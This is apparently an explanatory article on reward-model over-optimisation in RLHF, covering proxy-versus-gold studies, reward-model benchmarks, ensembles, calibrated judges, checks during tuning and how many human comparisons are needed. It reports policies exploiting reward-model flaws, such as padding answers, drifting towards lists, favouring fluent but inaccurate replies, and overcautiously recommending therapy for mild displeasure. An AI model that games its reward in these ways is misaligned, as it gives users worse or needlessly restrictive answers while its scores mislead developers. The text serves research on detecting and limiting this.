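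Scores other than learned reward models also fail in this way. The same researchers used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to optimise ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. Human preference peaked earlier and much lower than it did with the reward models. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than guessing, when the summaries came from the tuned model. The reward models still agreed with them on 62% of comparisons between the tuned model's summaries.

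### Two reward models from one dataset

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a cheaper check than having people compare every version of a policy. The researchers split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimised policies against the first model and used the second only to score the results. If a policy exploits quirks that the first model picked up from its half of the data, the second model should not reward them.

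They did this with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one series, they trained every policy against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first reward model gave higher average scores than the second, but someone with only the first score would have had no reason to stop there. Larger reward models were more robust.

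The paper warns that the two reward models may fail in the same way, because both learned from the same pool of crowdworkers judging responses from the same language models. If crowdworkers tend to prefer a confident tone, both scores will rise as the policy becomes more confident, whether or not it is right. In another experiment, the project's reward models strongly preferred a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections to a reply that admitted not knowing. A model trained on the other half of the data would probably have shared that preference. So although a gap between the two scores is good evidence of over-optimisation, agreement between them is only weak evidence that there is none. The test also capped responses at 32 tokens, so it was unlikely to reveal flaws that appear only in long answers.

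The researchers had crowdworkers compare versions of their final policies and expressed the results as Elo scores, as used in chess. A reward difference of one point corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The crowdworkers' ratings improved significantly during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

A significant part of the shortfall came from a shift in prompts rather than from over-optimisation against the reward model. During training, the policy wrote only the final reply in a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the human test the models being compared wrote every reply. When the researchers applied the reward model to the conversations from the human test, its ratings came considerably closer to the crowdworkers'.

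Earlier in the project, the researchers had also seen over-optimisation in their models' answers. Many policies gave the same exaggerated answers to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. In a run from that period, harmlessness scores had risen to the upper end of the range in the training data while helpfulness scores were still well inside it, so the harmlessness score alone would have made the model look like an excellent assistant.

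### Tuning without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference policy. The quantity β × log [policy(y) / reference(y)] replaces the reward. The policy generates no responses during this training, so it cannot find by trial and error what a reward model overrates.

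Quality still rises and then falls in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity, and tried seven values of β for each. They measured quality by the win rate against the dataset's own summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge.

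For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then declined. The smallest model got worse almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Runs with a weak constraint on KL divergence were often at their best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The results support a rise followed by a fall, but they don't show which formula describes it.

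The usual training statistics did not reveal the decline either. One of these is accuracy, measured as for a reward model by how often the policy's implicit reward ranks the preferred response first. Rafailov and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, neither this accuracy nor the training loss had a discernible relationship with the win rate.

GPT-4 was the gold standard, so these curves show a decline in one LLM judge's preference for the policies' outputs. Curves based on human judgments might peak at a different point. The policies were not trained against GPT-4, however, so training put no particular pressure on them to exploit its weaknesses.

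### From a synthetic gold standard to people

In the Reddit study, human preference also rose and then fell, which is some evidence that the synthetic curves have the right general shape. Human preference could still peak at a different distance or decline by a different amount.

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the one between the labels and what people want. The riddle shows how much the second mismatch can matter. The best of 30,000 draws was a sentence about a pothole, which got a gold reward of 0.55, compared with 0.48 for "A sponge". The answer had improved by the experiment's standard, but most people would call it wrong.

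They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. Their gold and proxy models all had the GPT-3 architecture, and any error the models share cancels out of the measured gap. If both overrate long answers by half a point, a policy that learns to write long answers gains half a point of gold reward without giving better answers. The gold model also learned from human comparisons of fairly ordinary responses, so its scores for heavily optimised ones are extrapolations. The synthetic gap is therefore more likely to be too small than too large, though a gold model could also penalise an unusual style that people would not mind.

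Noise is another difference, because real annotators often disagree. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give some idea of its effect in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, where they repeated the synthetic design with newer models. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward for any value of n. That peak rose slowly but predictably with the number of training comparisons.

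In some runs, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. Two annotators with that much noise would agree at most 66% of the time, less than the 72% among labellers in the Reddit study. The slow rise persisted, although the formula fitted somewhat less tightly, so random disagreement of a realistic size doesn't seem to disrupt the pattern. The experiment did not include biases that annotators share, which could have a different effect because they don't average out as the data grow.

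The new experiment also didn't tune a model. Besides best-of-n, it approximated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to the higher-scoring responses among the 8,192 from the untuned model. This approximation cannot reproduce a policy that learns to write things the original model would almost never write, and it was with reinforcement learning that the Reddit study's labellers saw quality fall. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with trained policies to future work.

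## Can a better reward model make the score trustworthy?

In the synthetic experiments, policies could be tuned for longer against larger reward models before over-optimisation set in, so an obvious remedy is to build a better reward model. Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed set of held-out labelled comparisons, which requires no tuning run. This accuracy doesn't establish whether tuning against the reward model will produce a good policy, or whether the reward model will score that policy correctly.

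### Does held-out accuracy predict the policy?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies. They then measured how much gold reward a policy gained from tuning against a proxy, as a fraction of what it would have gained from tuning against the gold model directly, and called the shortfall "regret".

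The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used public set of comparisons, had a correlation with the policies' results of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the classic reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) run without a KL penalty. Accuracy therefore accounted for about 57% of the variance in results under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. Reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies with quite different regret.

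Accuracy would be a perfect guide if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Write s for the share of a proxy gain that is also a gain in gold reward. Then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

so an accuracy of 75% means that half of the gain is real, and 85% means that about 80% of it is. Wen and colleagues computed this relationship numerically and found that some of their reward models did not follow it. With one reward model as the gold standard, gold reward hardly fell under heavy best-of-n selection. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, although some of these proxies were about as accurate as those in the first case.

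One reason is that accuracy weights every comparison equally, whereas optimisation depends mostly on how the reward model orders the better responses. For PPO, accuracy predicted regret best when the test compared high-ranking responses with middling ones. For best-of-n, which optimises less aggressively, comparing middling responses with poor ones worked better. Accuracy also became a worse predictor of the PPO results as the researchers replaced more of the test prompts with paraphrases.

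The gold standard in that study was another reward model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They had nine popular reward models score 16 responses that one Llama model had written to each of 8,000 prompts. They built a set of comparisons from each reward model's scores and used DPO to tune a copy of the Llama model on each set. They then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, and collected 12,190 votes.

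The Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark includes 16,038 earlier comparisons by Arena users. A reward model's accuracy on these comparisons had a 77% correlation with the human ratings of the language model tuned on its scores. The correlation rose to 80% when the researchers judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, perhaps because the model being tuned can exploit any weak area. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human ratings. Four of the nine tuned models scored slightly below the untuned Llama model, though within the margin of error, and one of those four was tuned with a 340-billion-parameter reward model.

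The correlation of 0.77 is imprecise because it is based on nine models, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also identified accuracy as the best predictor after comparing many measures against the same votes. They note that DPO may cause less over-optimisation than PPO, so the result may not carry over to PPO.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. The researchers also used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on these tasks was 0.87.

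The results for PPO were very different. One policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, was tuned against 17 reward models. It started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version tuned with DPO on similar data reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores as low as 49.8 and as high as 68.5 brought the policy to about the same level as DPO. Performance dropped significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or if the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Some of the top-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy.

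The levelling-off may partly reflect how Malik and colleagues reported their results. For each reward model, they reported results from the checkpoint (saved version of the policy) that did best on the tasks themselves, across several training settings. This hides any decline after the peak, so a reward model that allows severe over-optimisation late in training could look as good as one that doesn't.

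### Why the correlations differ

Part of the explanation is the range of reward models in each study. A correlation shrinks when researchers compare only similar reward models. If accuracy and results have a correlation of 0.87 over a wide range, restricting the reward models to half the spread in accuracy lowers it to about 0.66, and restricting them to a quarter lowers it to about 0.40, even though the underlying relationship is the same. Malik and colleagues tested a very wide range with best-of-16, whereas Frick and colleagues deliberately chose strong reward models that would be hard to tell apart.

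The amount of optimisation also matters. A test of the reward model on ordinary responses is less relevant to PPO than to best-of-16, because PPO can move the policy further from those responses. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy makes this worse, because the reward model may be scoring responses unlike its training data even before optimisation begins.

Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the original RewardBench. A higher RewardBench score went with better policies in the study by Wen and colleagues, where the reward models differed only in label noise, but not among released reward models. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less for other developers' reward models than for their own, which they take as a possible sign of such tuning.

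Held-out accuracy is therefore useful for rejecting poor reward models, but much less useful for choosing among good ones. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey of reward models for reasoning tasks, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also warn that accuracy may not match performance in use. Even if the two correlated perfectly, accuracy would only help a developer choose which reward model to tune against. The resulting policy could still receive a score that overstates its quality.

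### Which errors do harm

Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how individual mistakes affect policy-gradient training, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO. In the simplest case they analyse, each response y has its own adjustable score, called a logit, that determines its probability. Training changes the logit at the rate

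policy(y) × [proxy reward of y − average proxy reward of the policy].

A response therefore gains ground only if it scores above the policy's current average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

Many errors are therefore nearly harmless. If a poor response scores below average, training makes it rarer, however inaccurate the score is. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, at least for a while. The proof covers only rewards between −1 and 1, and the maximum starting probability it allows for such a response shrinks exponentially with the length of training. It does not rule out rare but disastrous errors that a policy can reach under prolonged optimisation.

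Some errors in the reward model help training. Suppose the policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% and bad ones 69%, with gold rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The formula gives a rate of 0.014 for the excellent answer and 0.37 for the mediocre one, so training initially favours the mediocre answer by a factor of 26. The policy can then keep producing the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, only the excellent answer scores above average, and the policy moves straight towards it.

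The same mechanism can also make the policy stall at a common bad response if the reward model mistakenly rates it as mediocre, even though the best response still has the highest score. The more familiar danger is that a bad response outscores the best one, and training then leads the policy to it.

The theory covers a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues saw similar stalling in a real language model. They trained it to satisfy two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for meeting both could teach it both. In some other cases, half credit worked better.

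From this analysis they derived a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a wrong ordering if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average for that prompt. For example, if the preferred response scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.5 and the policy averages 0.8, the wrong ordering does not count, because training would make the rejected response rarer anyway. The same reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

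The researchers tested the measure by tuning four small language models against 13 reward models each, with another reward model as the gold standard. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The 13 reward models' RewardBench 2 scores varied widely, so a narrow range of scores is unlikely to explain the weak correlation. Mismatched base models may partly explain it, because the four language models came from three families and no single reward model could match them all. Shang and colleagues also suggest that rankings contain only coarse information about the gold reward, and that test sets often miss the relevant prompts and responses. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the results much less well than accuracy on examples from the tuning prompts did.

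### Combining several reward models

A developer can train several reward models instead of looking for the best one, and be cautious where they disagree. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random seeds or, preferably, different pretrained models.
2. Put their scores on a common scale, for example by subtracting each one's average on the reference policy's responses to the same prompt, since reward scores have no natural zero.
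3. Combine the scores pessimistically, by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average.
4. Tune the policy against the combined score, and record how much the members disagree as tuning proceeds.

Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and another response 0.6, 1.0, 3.5, 3.9 and 4.5. The second response has the higher average, 2.7 against 2.0. But the first ranks higher if the developer uses the lowest score, 1.8 against 0.6, or subtracts half the variance from the average, 1.99 against 1.44. Both of these pessimistic rules penalize the second response for its wide spread, which suggests that the training comparisons did not settle how good it is.

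*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a larger reward model as the gold standard. Combining the members' scores pessimistically practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-n sampling and improved the final gold reward by up to 70%. In PPO it reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. The results held with 25% of the labels reversed. But random reversals are an easy case for an ensemble because they do not push all the members towards the same mistake.

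*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models trained on real preference data could have similar accuracy on ordinary responses but give very different scores to a tuned policy. Ensembles of reward models helped, and they helped more when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final training on comparisons. But they did not eliminate the problem, because all members shared some errors. In one task, the ensembles did not stop the tuned policies from drifting towards writing their answers as lists.

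A simple formula shows the limit. If each of k reward models has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of c, the variance of the average error is

v × [c + (1 − c)/k].

If the errors of the reward models have equal variance and a pairwise correlation of c = 0.5, averaging five models' scores reduces the error variance by 40%, and adding more models can't reduce it by more than 50%. Taking the lowest score doesn't help with a shared error either, because every model overrates the response.

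### Calibration on the policy's own answers

A more direct approach is to check the score against the truth while the policy is changing. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) does this on mathematics problems. The reward is the probability that a judge model with about 26 billion parameters assigns to the final answer being correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor average this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from other models. They keep the judge and the adjustment fixed throughout tuning.

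Unlike an ordinary reward score, a probability can be checked against how often answers are correct. If the judge gives 100 answers a probability of 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. To compute the calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten bins by predicted probability and averaged the gaps between each bin's average prediction and its share of correct answers, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. An ordinary reward model did badly when they treated its raw scores as log-odds of correctness, predicting 90% where the true rate was 47%. This is unsurprising, because such a score only has meaning relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

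The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 25,600 answers over 100 training steps, and the researchers compared each with an answer key that the judge never saw. The judge's calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model's ordinary next-word probabilities. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, so the score did not become inflated. On separate test problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. It reached 76.9% when trained on the answer key itself and 72.8% when trained on a random reward.

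The better-calibrated judge did not clearly produce the better policy. The other judge's policy reached 75.5%, and the difference was within the uncertainty of the test. Calibration is also not enough, because a judge that gave every answer a score equal to the policy's average accuracy would be perfectly calibrated but useless for training.

When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the reward became overconfident despite the earlier calibration. It averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. A developer without an answer key would have overestimated the success rate by two-thirds.

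The researchers could measure calibration easily because these tasks all had answer keys. For a request such as "help me write a difficult email", each check would need human judgement, and people might disagree. The experiment also used only one run per reward, 100 steps and a small policy, with a much larger judge from the researchers' own company. It shows that a score can stay accurate while a policy changes, but not that it would do so for open-ended tasks or under heavier optimisation.

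### Checks during tuning

An evaluator can watch for several signs that a rising reward score has stopped tracking quality.

**An independent scorer**, which can be a second reward model or a judge, scores each saved version of the policy, as in the Anthropic paper's check. Ideally, it has a different base model and different training data from the reward model used in training. Nobody should use it to train the policy or choose the final version, because that would be optimising against it too. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward systems that change during training, uses several judges for the final evaluation to depend less on any one of them.

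**The spread of scores.** Li and colleagues show that a fixed scorer can saturate, so that later responses all score within a narrow range. The score then no longer separates better responses from worse ones, and a flat average doesn't show that the policy has stopped changing. If the mean rises but the median doesn't, a few extreme scores may account for the gain, and the evaluator should read those responses.

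A reward that rises with length may reflect padding, so the evaluator can compare scores among responses of similar length. But longer answers don't prove there is a problem. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the average answer grew from 837 tokens to 1,056 with the calibrated reward and to 1,049 with the answer key.

The evaluator should record the policy's KL divergence when someone last checked the score against human judgement. No value is safe for every reward model, but a check made at 5 nats is weak evidence about a policy at 50 nats.

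**Fresh labels on current responses.** People compare the current policy's responses with the reference policy's, and the evaluator checks how closely the resulting win rate matches the reward model's prediction. People can also compare pairs of current responses, which shows how accurate the reward model is on what the policy writes now. Only this one of the five checks measures human preference directly, so it can reveal an error that every automatic scorer shares. Developers can later use these labels to update the reward model, but they then need new labels to test it.

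## How many human comparisons are needed?

Developers use human comparisons both to train reward models and to measure finished policies. More comparisons keep improving a reward model, but with steeply diminishing returns, so training has no natural stopping point. Measuring which of two models is better takes a definite number of comparisons, which depends mainly on how close the models are in quality.

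### Comparisons to train a reward model

Aouad and colleagues asked how much a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K nats. They found that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √(min{log M, K}), so more data raises the limit only when log M is the smaller term, and more tuning helps only when K is.

In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For any given prompt, a random fraction p of these responses would be suitable answers. The developer picks M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards and may then use the results in any way to choose answers. The average gain over the reference policy is at most

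σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K, σ√(2K), follows from the same argument as the earlier KL bound on average error, applied to gold reward instead of the error.

The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The comparisons carry no information about any other response, so the expected reward of the others stays at the average. At best, the policy always gives the highest-reward response among those that are both in the data and suitable for the prompt. On average, there are at most 2pM such responses. The best of N independent Gaussian draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average response.

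If p is 1%, the data limit reaches 5 nats with about 7,400 comparisons, 6 nats with 20,100, and 10 nats with 1.1 million. Where data is the limit, each further nat of usable KL divergence multiplies the number of comparisons needed by e, or about 2.7. Going from 5 to 6 nats raises the maximum gain only from 3.16σ to 3.46σ.

The factor of 2.7 is optimistic because it comes from an upper bound. To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure that compares every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses. Its guarantee contains log(p√(2M)), so each further nat takes 7.4 times as many comparisons. For large M and K, the upper bound on the gain and the guaranteed gain differ by a factor of at most about √2.

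### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law in the synthetic experiment described earlier. They measured the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy, using training sets of M = 600 to M = 300,000 comparisons. They then fitted several formulas to the results of ten proxies with 0.6 billion parameters each. Growth with √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation (R²), compared with 80.3% for growth with √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. The data clearly rule out a gain that doubles when the number of comparisons doubles.

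The evidence for the square root is much less clear. Log M had an R² of 0.990, and with noisy labels it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M. The choice matters mainly for extrapolation. Another 500-fold increase in data, to 150 million comparisons, would bring as much gain as the first if the gain follows log M, but 77% as much if it follows √(log M).

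Reward models trained on human labels also improve slowly as data is added, although these results measure the reward model's accuracy and not the quality of a policy. In the Reddit study, each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

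The law has not been tested with human preferences or trained policies. It also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, which excludes the common practice of comparing the latest responses from an improving policy. The Anthropic project collected 22,000 comparisons this way, from models that it updated about once a week. The experiment also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. The smallest training set covered only two prompts, so part of the improvement may come from a wider range of topics.

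Independence is probably the theory's least realistic assumption. In the theory, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model applies what it learns from one response to similar ones. The fraction p loosely represents this generalisation, but there is no obvious way to measure p for a real model. The law therefore describes how returns diminish, but not how many comparisons a developer should collect. The Anthropic project collected about 162,000 in all.

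### Comparisons to measure a win rate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether people prefer a tuned policy to its predecessor. Let w be the true win rate. If the comparisons are independent, the number needed is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + z × √(w(1 − w))]² / (w − 0.5)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when the two models are equally good. The value of z sets the power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference. It is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%.

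| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,560 |
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |

Halving the margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. For a win rate near 50%, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3 points takes about 1,070 comparisons, and one of plus or minus 1 point takes about 9,600.

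An evaluator with 200 comparisons would detect a true win rate of 55% only 29% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" from such a test is very weak evidence that two models are equally good. Lee (2026) makes this point about Chatbot Arena in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had win rates between 40% and 60%. Most pairs were much easier to tell apart, with a median margin of 32 points, which takes about 26 votes to detect. However, Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes. A developer comparing successive versions of one model is more likely to face small margins.

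Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a pilot of 50 implies a full study of about 731 judgements. But the 95% interval around that pilot result runs from 42% to 70%. The study would need fewer than 70 judgements if the true rate were 70%, but more than 26,000 if it were 51%. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter and choose a sample size large enough to detect it.

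Researchers have often not planned how many human comparisons to collect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined papers with human evaluations from EMNLP 2019, a conference on language processing, and found only one power analysis. More recently, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) calculated beforehand that distinguishing a 65% win rate from 50% at 90% power would take about 114 observations.

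### When the formula asks for too few

The formula counts only decisive comparisons. If 30% of judgements are ties, 783 decisive ones take about 1,120 judgements in total.

This calculation also assumes that the two policies are compared directly with each other. Many evaluations instead compare each policy with a common opponent and subtract the win rates. If both rates are near 50%, a direct win rate of 55% corresponds to a difference of about 5 points. Detecting that difference takes about 1,570 comparisons for each policy, or four times as many in total as a direct comparison. Using the same prompts for both policies reduces the number needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the differences prompt by prompt, because two models tend to do well and badly on the same questions. If their results had a correlation of 0.3, the number of comparisons would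 fall by 30%.

Comparisons that share a prompt are usually not independent. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so the variance was nine times as large. Comparisons drawn from a ranking are also related. One InstructGPT ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but they all depend on one person's view of nine texts. When the researchers shuffled these comparisons into one dataset as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they had to process all the comparisons from each prompt together.

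Focusing human judgements on the most revealing prompts can reduce the number needed if the difference between the models is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt. Lee proves that no such allocation substantially helps in the worst case if the difference is spread across many kinds, which is usual in open-ended evaluation.

### How often annotators agree

People who see the same two responses often prefer different ones. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. In the InstructGPT project, labellers who supplied training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. In the Reddit study, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons in the training data, and the researchers agreed among themselves on 73% of a smaller set. The Anthropic project did not select workers for agreement, and its researchers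 and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

Agreement rates depend heavily on the responses being compared. In the Reddit study, agreement between labellers and researchers ranged from about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons to about 65% for the least proficient on the hardest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same tuned policy, which is the kind developers need to keep a reward model accurate as tuning proceeds.

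Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, offered four responses at a time. The researchers picked the same one about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, but agreed with hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69% of judgements about helpfulness and 67% about safety, but on only 62% when they had to give one overall preference. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both direct comparisons and separate seven-point ratings of the same responses. The preference implied by the ratings differed from the direct comparison in 58% of 500 cases, counting ties as a possible verdict.

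Papers on recent datasets report much higher agreement, but their figures are not comparable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 samples, each judged by three to five people. Weighted kappa measures agreement, penalising large disagreements more than small ones, and is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Before calculating it, the researchers kept only the three judgements of each sample that agreed best, and dropped the sample if even those differed widely. Without such filtering, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 in two other datasets, one of them an earlier HelpSteer dataset.

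### What random errors cost

Suppose every pair has a right answer and annotators pick the wrong one at random with probability e. The observed win rate is then

0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true win rate − 0.5).

An error rate of e multiplies the win rate's margin over 50% by 1 − 2e, so the sample has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². That factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10% and 4 at 25%. With 25% errors, a true win rate of 60% appears as 55%, and detecting it takes 783 comparisons instead of 194.

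The error rate e can be estimated from how often two annotators agree. If both have error rate e and make errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is a = (1 − e)² + e². Then (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1, so annotator error multiplies the required sample size by 1/(2a − 1).

| Agreement rate | Implied error rate | Growth in sample | Comparisons to detect a true 55% |
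|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.25 | 980 |
| 77.3% | 13% | 1.8 | 1,430 |
| 72.6% | 16% | 2.2 | 1,730 |
| 63% | 25% | 3.8 | 3,010 |

The last row assumes that the two annotators are equally reliable. The 63% agreement in the Anthropic project was between researchers and crowdworkers. If the researchers had made no errors, the crowdworkers' error rate would have been 37%, and the sample would need to be about 15 times as large.

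Having several annotators judge each pair reduces errors, but a fixed number of judgements is usually better used on more pairs. At an error rate of 16%, a majority of three annotators is wrong only 7% of the time. Detecting a true win rate of 55% then takes about 1,070 pairs instead of 1,730, but about 3,200 judgements, because each pair is judged three times. Repeated judgements are worthwhile only if prompts and responses are scarce or expensive to prepare.

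Training appears to tolerate random errors fairly well. Aouad and colleagues prove the same √(log M) growth for noisy labels, but with a smaller guaranteed gain. The Reddit researchers usually collected one label per comparison, and discarding the labels annotators were less confident in made the reward model less accurate. Label errors do lower the model's measured accuracy, because even a perfect reward model will match only 84% of the labels if 16% are wrong.

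### When disagreement is not error

The calculation above does not hold if people want different things. Suppose 55% of users prefer brief answers and 45% prefer detailed ones, and that every annotator reports their own preference without mistakes. Two random annotators will agree 50.5% of the time. Treating this disagreement as carelessness would multiply the required sample by 100, but the true win rate of the brief answers is 55%, and 783 comparisons are enough to detect it.

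Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which kind of disagreement is more common. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting ties and slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these pairs to look for causes. Response length played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs in one dataset and 44% in the other, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Errors in the responses, which one annotator may notice and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that matters such as style, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements.

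This is good evidence that much disagreement has a sensible explanation, but it doesn't measure carelessness. Two responses may differ in length without that being the reason annotators disagreed about them. The Reddit study suggests that people can also settle many disagreements. Its researchers agreed on about 65% to 80% of comparisons when they worked separately, and on about 95% when they discussed them. They may have pointed out facts that others had missed, or deferred to one another. A cleaner test would be to show annotators the same pair again some weeks later, since stable tastes should produce the same answer and random errors often would not.

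An evaluator who wants to detect a certain win rate among careful judges needs a larger sample to correct for annotators' random errors. If the planned win rate comes from earlier results with similar annotators, it already includes their errors, and correcting again would count them twice.

To average out differences in taste, a study needs more annotators. If individual annotators' win rates for a policy have a standard deviation of 10 points, a study with 20 equally active annotators estimates the wider population's win rate with a standard error of at least 2.2 points, however many comparisons each annotator makes. At one stage of the Anthropic project, about 20 crowdworkers had supplied 80% of the data. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions contributed to the HelpSteer3 dataset.

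## Why is human preference data slow and expensive to collect?

A developer who wants 783 comparisons has to find people who can judge the responses, teach them the task, connect them to the model and check their work. After tuning changes the model, the developer has to repeat much of this work.

### One collection from start to finish

AI companies publish little about how they buy preference data. Lambert gives an unusually detailed account. In his example, a smaller contract worth about $500,000, a vendor delivers comparisons every week for six weeks. His account is based on one practitioner's experience of a fast-moving market, and he expects the process to become more automated.

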